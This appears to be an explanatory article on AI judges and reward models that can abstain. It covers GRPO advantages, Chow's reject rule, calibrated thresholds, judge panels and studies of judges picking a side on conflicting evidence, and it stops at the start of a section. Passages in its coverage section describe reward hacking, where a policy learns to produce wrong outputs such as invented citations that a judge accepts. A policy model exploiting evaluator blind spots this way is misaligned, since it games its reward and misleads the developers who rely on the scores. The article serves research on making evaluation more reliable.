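# Reward models and AI judges that can say they cannot judge

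## What it means for an evaluator to abstain

A large language model first learns to predict text. Many developers later improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator can be a person, another AI model or an ordinary program.

Evaluators cannot assess every output. An AI judge may face a claim about an event that happened after its training data ends, or a test suite may crash before it reaches the program it should test. Most evaluators return a score anyway. An evaluator that abstains returns no verdict, so the output's reward is undefined, written ⊥. This differs from the better-known practice of training the model itself to answer "I don't know". For that purpose, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) used a reward of 1 for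 a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one output it samples for a prompt. Evaluators differ mainly in where their verdicts come from.

Human raters are the oldest source of feedback, but they are slow and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore put a reward model between the humans and the policy. While the policy played a video game or moved a simulated robot, people compared pairs of short clips of its behavior. The reward model learned to predict those comparisons and gave a numerical score to everything the policy did. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions.

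An AI judge is a language model that reads another model's output and gives a verdict. Some judges can compare the output with a correct answer, but a reference-free judge has only the question and the output, so it must rely on what it learned in training or can look up. A verifier accepts or rejects an output, for instance by running a program against tests or comparing a final answer with an answer key. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on such checks, usually with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

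In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of 500 math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI verifier on the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The pattern has exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

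The last part of the loop turns scores into changes in the policy. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and compares each one with the others. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

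If four rollouts have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, so training makes the first two outputs more likely and the last two less likely. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation gets about ±0.87 instead; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.) If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

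Because the comparison is relative, one wrong verdict changes every advantage in the group. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts the third rollout, so that the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to about 0.43, and the advantages become +0.58 for the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the fourth. The wrong output's advantage has risen from −1 to +0.58, so training now encourages it, and the advantages of the two correct outputs have fallen from +1 to +0.58. If the evaluator instead abstains on the third rollout, the rewards are 1, 1, ⊥ and 0, and the formula has no value for ⊥. Whoever runs the training then has to drop the rollout, fill in a number or get a verdict from another source.

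### Earlier forms of the option to decline

The idea that a classifier should sometimes refuse to answer is much older than language models. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) traces it to a 1957 rule by C. K. Chow for machines that recognize characters, under which the machine refuses whenever no candidate is probable enough. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this rule and from 1970 papers by Chow and Martin Hellman. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the option to deep networks. It describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that gives an answer and one that determines for each input whether to release that answer or return "don't know".

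In that literature, when a machine refuses a case, a person normally handles it and the machine does nothing more. But when an evaluator refuses a case in a training loop, how the refusal is treated affects what the policy learns.

Christiano and colleagues let raters prefer one of two clips, call them equally good, or report that they could not compare them. For the first two answers, the system stored the pair with a label that split a weight of 1 between the clips. A preferred clip got all of it, and equally good clips got half each. If the rater could not compare the clips, the system left the pair out of the database.

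A tie and a missing comparison therefore affect the reward model differently. The model's error on a tie is smallest when it predicts that each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred, which happens when it gives both the same total reward. So a tie teaches the model that the two clips are worth the same. A missing pair adds nothing to the error, and the model's scores for those clips depend on what it learned from other comparisons. Treating "cannot compare" as a tie would have taught the model that two clips were equal when no rater had said so.

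The reward model could not learn to abstain, because it had no output for "cannot compare". When the policy later produced behavior similar to what raters had declined to compare, the model scored it like any other behavior. The researchers accounted for raters' mistakes separately, by assuming a 10% chance that a human answer was random.

### Four reasons for "cannot judge"

An evaluator may lack a basis for a verdict for several reasons, and the remedy for one is often useless for another.

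The simplest reason to abstain is too little evidence. A reference-free judge may lack information about a rare person or a recent event, and the remedy is to find more. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a judge for factual questions that first evaluates an answer from its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and evaluates again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the case for human review. In one configuration, close to half the cases needed no search. A reward model cannot search, but it has a similar difficulty with outputs unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on such cases novelty rejection. The natural remedy there is to label more outputs of that type. Both remedies depend on the evaluator detecting that it lacks evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for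 German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) treats whether AI judges can do this as an open question.

Conflicting evidence looks similar from outside, but searching harder does not resolve it. Xu's example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contains a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three AI judges saw both and could have returned "conflicting", but it returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96. As Xu points out, no evidence was missing, so more retrieval would not have helped. Such a case needs a verdict that records the conflict, or a reason to prefer one side, such as a better source or a later date. Some conflicts in another of Xu's datasets are between versions of Wikipedia text before and after an edit, and specifying the claim's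 date might settle those.

Some questions have no single right verdict even when the evaluator has all the facts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of helpfulness, where raters may reasonably disagree about how long an answer should be, and toxicity, which depends on the cultural context. Neither a search nor a stronger judge helps, because the question is underspecified. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable, or adding a "Maybe" to "Yes" and "No". A developer could also specify the audience in the instructions. When Guerdan and colleagues selected an AI judge for toxicity by its agreement with forced single labels, it performed 34% worse than the judge they selected with a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

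Technical failures are unrelated to the quality of the output. A test environment may be broken, a request may time out, or a judge may return text that the software cannot read. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), an account of training a coding agent, 6.9% of the task environments were invalid, most of them because they failed a check of their own starting state. The developers removed environments that failed consistently and retried those with intermittent errors, instead of scoring them all as zero. Under GRPO, an environment that always fails wastes computation because it gives every rollout a zero and provides no learning signal. Intermittent errors are more harmful because they can change a correct solution's reward from 1 to 0 and push the policy away from that solution.

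Retrying suits this kind of failure. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a training setup that retried its AI judge up to three times to reduce invalid outputs. But software that retries until it gets a verdict will also erase genuine abstentions. Xu avoided this by retrying once, and only after a connection error. In one set of 1,140 requests, 21 needed a retry, and all of them then succeeded.

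These four do not cover every case. Hendrickx and colleagues describe models that are too simple for the relationship they should learn, and more data does not fix that either. Similarly, a judge that has a complete argument in front of it but cannot follow it needs to be replaced by a more capable evaluator.

Neither a bare ⊥ nor a single confidence score distinguishes between any of these, so it is more useful for the evaluator to give a reason when it abstains. Some evidence suggests that AI judges can do this. Xu's panel chose "insufficient" for 24 of 35 claims with inadequate evidence, and "conflicting" for 116 of 150 claims with mixed evidence.

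### Coverage, selective risk and blind spots

Two numbers describe an evaluator that can abstain. Coverage is the share of outputs on which it gives a verdict. Selective risk is the error rate among the verdicts it gives. (Badshah and colleagues call the second one the false discovery rate.) Here is an invented example with 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Evaluator abstains | Total |
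|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 50 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 6 | 20 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 24 | 20 | 100 |

The evaluator gives verdicts on 80 of 100 outputs, so coverage is 80%. Ten of those verdicts are wrong (four wrong rejections and six wrong acceptances), so selective risk is 10/80, or 12.5%. If the evaluator had to guess on the other 20 outputs and got half of them right, it would make 10 more mistakes, and its error rate over all 100 outputs would be 20%.

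An evaluator can usually lower its selective risk by abstaining more. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off with an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to answer everything. When they set a target of 5% error, it answered about 96% of the test images. With a target of 1% it answered about 79%, and 0.9% of those answers were wrong.

The six wrong outputs that the evaluator accepted are what *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls accepted errors. If they have something in common, they point to a blind spot, which is a kind of output that the evaluator gets wrong while still giving a verdict. Gupta and Joshi mention AI judges that approved a response containing only a colon. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a lenient reference-free judge kept rewarding wrong answers, and one policy gave twice as many wrong answers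 when trained with that judge as when trained with an answer key.

Accepted errors matter more in training than in ordinary classification, because the policy can produce more of them. Average reward depends only on how many outputs the evaluator accepts. Suppose training reduces the 50 correct acceptances in the table to 45 and raises the six accepted errors to 15. Total acceptances rise from 56 to 60, so the average reward improves even though the policy has become worse at the task. This is reward hacking, and the evaluator's abstentions do not directly prevent it.

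Moya and colleagues proved that training logs alone cannot show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Two training runs can have the same prompts, starting model, algorithm and verifier, even though every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Because the algorithm uses only the verdicts, the logs of prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients have the same probability distribution in both runs, and an alarm based on those logs goes off equally often. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that nothing else in the record bears on correctness. An audit supplies the missing information by determining whether a sampled output is correct.

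An abstention, by contrast, appears in the log. Someone can count the ⊥s, read the outputs that received them, and send those outputs to a person or a stronger judge. A ⊥ does not show whether the output was right, and in the table 6 of the 20 abstentions were on correct answers. But the reviewer knows which 20 outputs to check, whereas the six accepted errors are among 56 acceptances that all have the same reward of 1.

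## How a judge decides that it cannot judge

An evaluator that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. The standard rule compares the expected loss from giving a verdict with the loss from abstaining, so it requires an estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right, which is hard to get from an AI judge.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong verdict costs E, an abstention costs A, and a right verdict costs nothing. If a verdict has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × E on average. That is cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p) × E < A, which rearranges to:

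p > 1 − A/E

This is Chow's rule, whose general properties Chow worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 10 and sending a case to a human carries a loss of 2. The threshold is then 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If an answer has a 90% chance of being correct, the expected loss from accepting it is 1, so the judge should accept. At 70%, the expected loss is 3 for accepting, 7 for rejecting and 2 for abstaining, so the judge should abstain. At 10%, it should reject. The probability estimate only has to be precise near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, for the same threshold, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

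The two kinds of mistake can carry different penalties. In a training loop, a wrong acceptance rewards a bad output, so a developer might set its penalty at 10 and the penalty for a wrong rejection at only 5. If the penalty for abstaining is still 2, the judge should accept when the output's probability of being good is above 80%, reject when it is below 40%, and abstain in between.

Often nobody can say how much worse an error is than an abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) considers two ways of stating the problem that don't require this comparison. One sets a maximum error rate and answers as many cases as possible, and the other sets a minimum share of cases to answer and makes as few errors as possible. The paper proves that the best strategy in both is still to answer when the risk of error is below some threshold. However,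 a target for the average error rate does not limit the risk of each case. If half the cases have a 2% risk of error and half have a 15% risk, a judge that answers all of them has an error rate of 8.5%, which meets a 10% target even though half its verdicts are riskier than that.

Franc and colleagues also showed that a confidence score only needs to rank cases correctly. If a judge's confidence is always too high, labeled examples can still show where to set the threshold. Using the inflated numbers directly in Chow's formula is a mistake, because *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong. A bad ranking is harder to fix. When wrong verdicts get as much confidence as right ones, no threshold separates them, and the judge can reach a low error rate only by abstaining on nearly everything.

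### Confidence signals from a single judge

Researchers usually test a confidence signal with two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

The simplest method is to ask the judge how confident it is. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had AI judges predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. GPT-4-turbo was right 72% of the time, but its stated confidence barely distinguished its correct predictions from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The much smaller Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.49. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90%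 of the time, whether or not they are correct.

Newer models can report their confidence more accurately with the right prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) used a prompt that told judges they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue for both verdicts before deciding. On a set of factual-consistency tasks, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Models from before 2025 lost accuracy with the same prompt, so advice about confidence signals can go out of date as models change.

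Token probabilities are the usual alternative. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, so software can read off the probability of "True" or "False" where the judge writes its verdict. In the experiment with GPT-4-turbo, this signal had an AUROC of 0.64. But *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that when a judge wrote its verdict in a structured format, at least 99.4% of these probabilities were above 0.999, which left almost no differences by which to rank the verdicts. For three open-weight Qwen judges, the probabilities were higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Qi and colleagues attribute these problems to the fact that token probabilities reflect how fluently the text continues, which can differ from how well the evidence supports the verdict. Several providers also withhold token probabilities.

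One method examines the judge's written reasoning, checking how many steps support the final verdict and whether quotations appear in the source. On three checks in a company's evaluation system, it flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors, while the remaining errors would have been trusted.

Another approach is to sample the judge several times and measure how often it gives the same verdict. This can detect a judge that is close to guessing, but a judge that is confidently wrong will probably repeat its error. Badshah and colleagues describe a Qwen judge that accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, calling this "a well-documented fact", when the actor was Johnny Depp. Sampling also takes more compute. Jung and colleagues generated 20 chains of reasoning per case with Mistral-7B, and the best AUROC on the chatbot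 answers was 0.57.

### Agreement among several judges

A panel of different models might seem to solve the problem of repeated mistakes, since one model's false belief need not be shared by the others. In practice, models share many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

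effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, about 99.99% of those unanimous verdicts would have been right, but only 90.9% were.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested what this means for a panel that decides whether to accept factual claims. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models judged the claims without any reference material. To exclude changes that were too hard to notice, Zhou and Lin measured shared errors only on false claims that a stronger model had caught. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of these claims when a number was wrong, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They unanimously accepted 3.1% when a name was wrong, 18 times the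 expected rate.

Checking only the cases where judges disagree misses such errors. On held-out claims with changed numbers, the panel's majority accepted 42.7% of the false ones. Sending every disagreement back to the same judges with trusted references reduced this to 20.1%. The remaining errors were exactly the false claims that all three judges had accepted, because unanimous verdicts never triggered a check.

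JuryProbe therefore tests the panel as a whole before anyone relies on it, using labeled false claims to estimate how often the judges make the same mistakes. If the shared errors exceed preset limits, the judges use references to recheck every claim that the majority accepts. This reduced false acceptances to zero for both numbers and names. For numbers, it took about half as many reference-based judgments as checking every claim, and for names it took even fewer. The panel still rejected about 40% of the true claims, because the policy rechecks only acceptances.

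The zero depends on good references, since each false claim directly contradicted the text that the judges received. On scientific claims, with a deliberately weak search tool, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptances of true claims also fell, from about 60% to about 30%. A panel of larger judges, with 27 to 72 billion parameters each, also shared errors, unanimously accepting 21 of 190 false scientific claims. A verdict is therefore not safe to trust just because the judges agree, though disagreement is still a good reason to abstain or investigate. On natural claims, Zhou and Lin found no panel that their test could reliably clear, and the method does not guarantee any particular error rate.

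### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues provide a guarantee. Their judges compare two outputs, and the aim is to match the preference of most human annotators. The method requires computing a confidence score and then choosing a threshold for it.

The confidence score comes from a method called simulated annotators. The prompt shows the judge a few past decisions by one human annotator, typically five, and asks it to predict that person's verdict on the new pair. The software does this for several annotators, usually five, and averages the judge's probabilities. If the five probabilities for output A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7. Where no individual records exist, the examples show majority preferences instead.

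With GPT-4-turbo and the chatbot answers, simulated annotators raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut calibration error from 0.22 to about 0.10. Real human preferences may explain only part of this gain. The AUROC was still 0.71 when the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, which suggests that much of the gain came from averaging over varied prompts.

The confidence threshold comes from a calibration set, usually 500 pairs with known human preferences. The procedure starts with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the humans on pairs where its confidence is above the threshold. From this count, it computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops at the last value for which the bound is within the target.

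The bound matters because a small sample can show low disagreement by chance. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and 200 calibration pairs are above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with humans on 16 of them, the observed rate is 8%, but the 90% upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements, the bound is about 8.8%, and the threshold passes.

Several judges can work in sequence, starting with the cheapest. A case moves to a stronger judge only if the current judge's confidence is below its threshold. Each judge's threshold is set separately, on the calibration cases that earlier judges declined. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains. The system applies these thresholds outside the models, so the method does not depend on a judge abstaining on its own.

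The guarantee is that, among new cases on which the system gives a verdict, the chance of matching the human majority is at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen limit on disagreement. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration set, and δ was 0.1 in the experiments. The guarantee mainly assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The order of testing also relies on disagreement generally rising as the threshold falls.

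The guarantee covers average agreement with people, not each verdict or topic, so the judge could be reliable on cooking questions and poor on legal ones. The people can also be wrong. The guarantee sets no minimum coverage, so a system that abstained on almost everything could still satisfy it.

The researchers tested the method with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in sequence, over 1,000 random splits of each dataset:

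| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a test set for AI judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The success rates are just above 90%, as a δ of 0.1 requires. On Chatbot Arena, average agreement was 85.8%, compared with about 78% when GPT-4 judged every case. GPT-4 gave 17.5% of the verdicts. Simpler ways to set the threshold were much less reliable. One treated GPT-4's token probability as accurate and answered whenever it reached 0.85. It covered 95.2% of cases but met the target in just 0.1% of runs. Another chose a GPT-4 threshold from the observed error rate in the calibration set, with no upper bound, and met the target in 54.4% of runs.

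Jung and colleagues also checked whether the system abstained on questions that people find hard to agree on. They collected three to five human judgments for each of 600 Chatbot Arena examples and measured the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer. This share averaged 0.815 for cases on which the system abstained and 0.902 for cases it evaluated. Differences in length and word overlap between the two outputs did not explain the abstentions. The system therefore tends to abstain on more subjective cases, though the 0.815 average means that people still largely agreed about many of the cases it declined.

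### Looking up evidence before abstaining

Badshah and colleagues built a factual judge that searches the web before it abstains. It needs one threshold for its first verdict and another for the verdict it gives after reading the top three search results. The calibration procedure chooses both thresholds together to cover as many cases as possible while keeping an upper bound on the error rate below the target.

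In the results below, a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged its own answers to questions from four datasets. The target was an error rate of at most 20%. Another AI model determined which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers.

| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | With search and a stricter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
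| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Search increased coverage on every dataset, and the observed error rate stayed within the target. The search results may not account for all of the increase, because coverage on HotpotQA was still 57% when the researchers used the prompt for the second verdict without them. Search also increased the judge's uncertainty in 14% to 29% of cases, mostly because results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

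The last column shows how much coverage drops when the guarantee is fully proven. The upper bound is valid for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure tries many pairs on the same calibration data and keeps the one with the best coverage, so a pair may look safe by chance. Correcting for this makes the guarantee valid for the chosen pair but lowers coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too cautious, because neighboring thresholds select almost the same cases, and they use the uncorrected version for their main results.

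A 20% error rate is also high for a training signal. With a target error rate of 5% and the uncorrected calibration, the same judge covered 12% of cases on TriviaQA and almost none on the other three datasets.

### Why the guarantee can lapse during training

All these thresholds rely on a fixed set of labeled examples, and their guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution. Training a policy against the judge breaks this assumption, because each update changes the outputs that the judge receives. Training also pushes the policy toward outputs that the judge accepts, including those it accepts wrongly.

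As a hypothetical example, suppose that 95% of the verdicts above the threshold concern ordinary answers, on which the judge is wrong 4% of the time. The other 5% concern answers with invented citations, on which it is wrong 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60%, or 6.8%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. Then the policy learns to invent citations because they often earn a reward, and the share of these answers rises to 30%. The error rate becomes 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 60%, or 20.8%, even though the judge, its confidence scores and its threshold have not changed.

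*ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for controlling false alarms in text classifiers, gives a limit on such damage. If a guarantee allows an error rate of α and the distribution then shifts by ε, the error rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. In the example, the mix of accepted verdicts has shifted by 25 percentage points, so the limit is 31.8%, and the actual rate is 20.8%. But this limit is of little use to someone who wanted 10%, and ε is usually unknown.

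Some shifts do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on the outputs of one group of chatbots and tested it on another. It still met each target in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and got many different pages, but the error rates stayed within their targets. Neither test involved a policy that had learned from the judge's verdicts. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), guarantees of this type can fail if someone updates the agent after calibration or chooses test cases adversarially. Reinforcement learning against a judge updates the agent at every step and has some of the effect of choosing test cases adversarially.

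One remedy, which *Range-GRPO* (2026) applies during training, is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the policy's current outputs. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of output that has no counterpart in the calibration set. *C-GRPO* (2026) instead recommends recalibrating at each saved version of the policy. When the threshold controls a judge's error rate, recalibrating requires fresh outputs with known correct verdicts, and an AI judge is meant to remove the need for those verdicts.

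A new calibration sample can also fail to reveal a problem that is just starting. Zhou and Lin began with a panel that their test had cleared on one type of false claim, then gradually replaced those claims with other types. When wrong numbers made up 10% of the false claims, a new sample led to a warning in nine of ten trials. It did so in only three trials with wrong names and four with false scientific claims. When wrong numbers replaced all the original false claims and nobody recalibrated, the panel accepted 42.9% of the wrong numbers.

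## Whether judges use the option when they have it

Software outside the judge applies the thresholds above. A simpler approach is to list "unsure" among the verdicts in the prompt. This works only if the judge picks "unsure" when it should and avoids it when it has enough information to decide.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, nine AI judges and ten physicians could rate answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or abstain. They were told to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations, and two of the strongest never did.

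A low abstention rate is not necessarily a fault. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as individual physicians did (chance-corrected agreement of 0.694, compared with 0.709), so it may have had little reason to abstain. To tell whether a judge abstains too rarely, researchers need cases where abstaining is the right answer.

### Choosing a side on mixed evidence

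Xu used two datasets with such cases. Judges read a claim and a fixed set of evidence, then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting. Xu calls it Cherry-pick Override when a judge chooses "supported" or "refuted" but the dataset's label is "conflicting".

The first dataset was a sample of 285 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection. Of these, 150 had conflicting evidence, 35 had insufficient evidence, and 100 had evidence that pointed one way. Human annotators had gathered the evidence, so a judge could not miss one side because of a poor search. The second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, had 250 claims. Xu created its 100 conflicting cases by putting a supporting and a refuting sentence from Wikipedia side by side.

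The prompt strongly encouraged the conflict label. It listed four situations that call for it, told judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". The judges still chose a side on many conflicting claims:

| Judge | Chose a side: conflicting evidence, AVeriTeC | Chose a side: insufficient evidence, AVeriTeC | Chose a side: conflicting evidence, VitaminC-Mixed | Correct on one-sided claims, AVeriTeC |
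|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | 17.1% | 30.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24.0% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36.0% | 68% |

Judges also chose a side when evidence was insufficient rather than conflicting. On VitaminC-Mixed, GPT-5.6 Terra did so equally often in both cases, and the other three individual judges did so 4 to 20 percentage points more often when evidence was insufficient. These comparisons are imprecise because the two datasets had only 35 and 50 claims with insufficient evidence.

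A judge can also get a low rate in the table by using the conflict label too freely. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate of the four individual judges on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims, but it also called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When Xu replaced the detailed instructions with the four labels and a brief explanation of each, the individual judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of AVeriTeC's conflicting claims. An intermediate version kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to reduce mixed cases to "refuted", but dropped the four situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well with this version as with the full prompt, while the two open-weight judges did much worse. It is unclear whether the detailed prompt led to more false conflict labels on one-sided claims, because Xu writes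 in one place that the brief version produced fewer and in another that the detailed one did.

### Noticing a conflict and deciding anyway

A judge might choose a side because it never noticed the conflict. To test this, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, with no mention of verdicts. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both significant support and significant refutation, and required a quotation for each.

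GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of the 44 AVeriTeC cases where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had decided correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict 7.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 11.6%, so they were not answering yes to everything.

Xu decided in advance that the test would count for a judge only if that judge recognized at least 70% of the conflicts it had originally labeled as conflicts. The two open-weight judges recognized 56% and 54%, so the test cannot show why they chose a side. Even for the other two, it shows only that they can find the conflict when a question directs them to it. They may not have noticed it while deciding on a verdict.

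In a second, more direct experiment, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with that list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33.

Token probabilities did not reveal these cases. Xu examined the probabilities for one judge, which wrote its reasoning before its verdict. In all 57 cases where the judge wrongly chose a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens at the start of the verdict, because the written reasoning had already settled on a side.

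### What the remedies left unsolved

Xu tried several ways to stop the three-model panel from choosing a side. Each reduced the number of wrong decisions on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims, but also the number of correct decisions on one-sided claims:

| Method | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts, without "conflicting" | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four verdicts, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
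| Four verdicts, "conflicting" if any judge chooses it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Majority vote, with average confidence of at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Majority vote, with a separate evidence check | 10.0% | 65% |
| Evidence check and confidence threshold together | 6.0% | 56% |

Offering the conflict label made the largest difference, but majority voting removed some of the benefit. In 13 of the 27 wrong decisions with complete votes, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted.

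The confidence threshold could not cleanly separate the remaining errors from correct decisions. The panel's average confidence was 0.902 when it wrongly chose a side on a conflicting claim and 0.933 when it correctly decided a one-sided claim.

For the evidence check, another model split each claim into parts and assessed the evidence for each one. If the evidence for any part was mixed, the software changed the verdict to "conflicting". The check flagged 13 of the panel's 28 wrong decisions, but also 21 of 100 one-sided claims. For example, it overruled a correct verdict that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a grueling fitness regime because the evidence on a minor part of the claim looked mixed. Combining the check with confidence made it easier to rank verdicts by risk. But when Xu compared the combination with a confidence threshold that let through about as many verdicts, the difference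 in errors was too small to distinguish from chance.

Having individual judges list the evidence first also had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side on 17 fewer claims, but wrongly gave the conflict label to 11 more one-sided claims. gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer wrong decisions, with no increase in false conflict labels. Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

All these percentages measure how often judges depart from the datasets' labels, and it is uncertain whether those labels are correct. Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial round, in which two people labeled 20 AVeriTeC claims. One thought three claims should keep the conflict label, and the other thought two different claims should. Some VitaminC-Mixed conflicts might also disappear if the claim had a date. The percentages may therefore overstate or understate how often judges are wrong.

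### How forced choices distort the comparison of judges

Disagreement between human raters also affects which judge a developer selects. Developers commonly ask raters for one label per item, combine the labels into a single "correct" answer, and choose the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when raters would consider more than one label reasonable.

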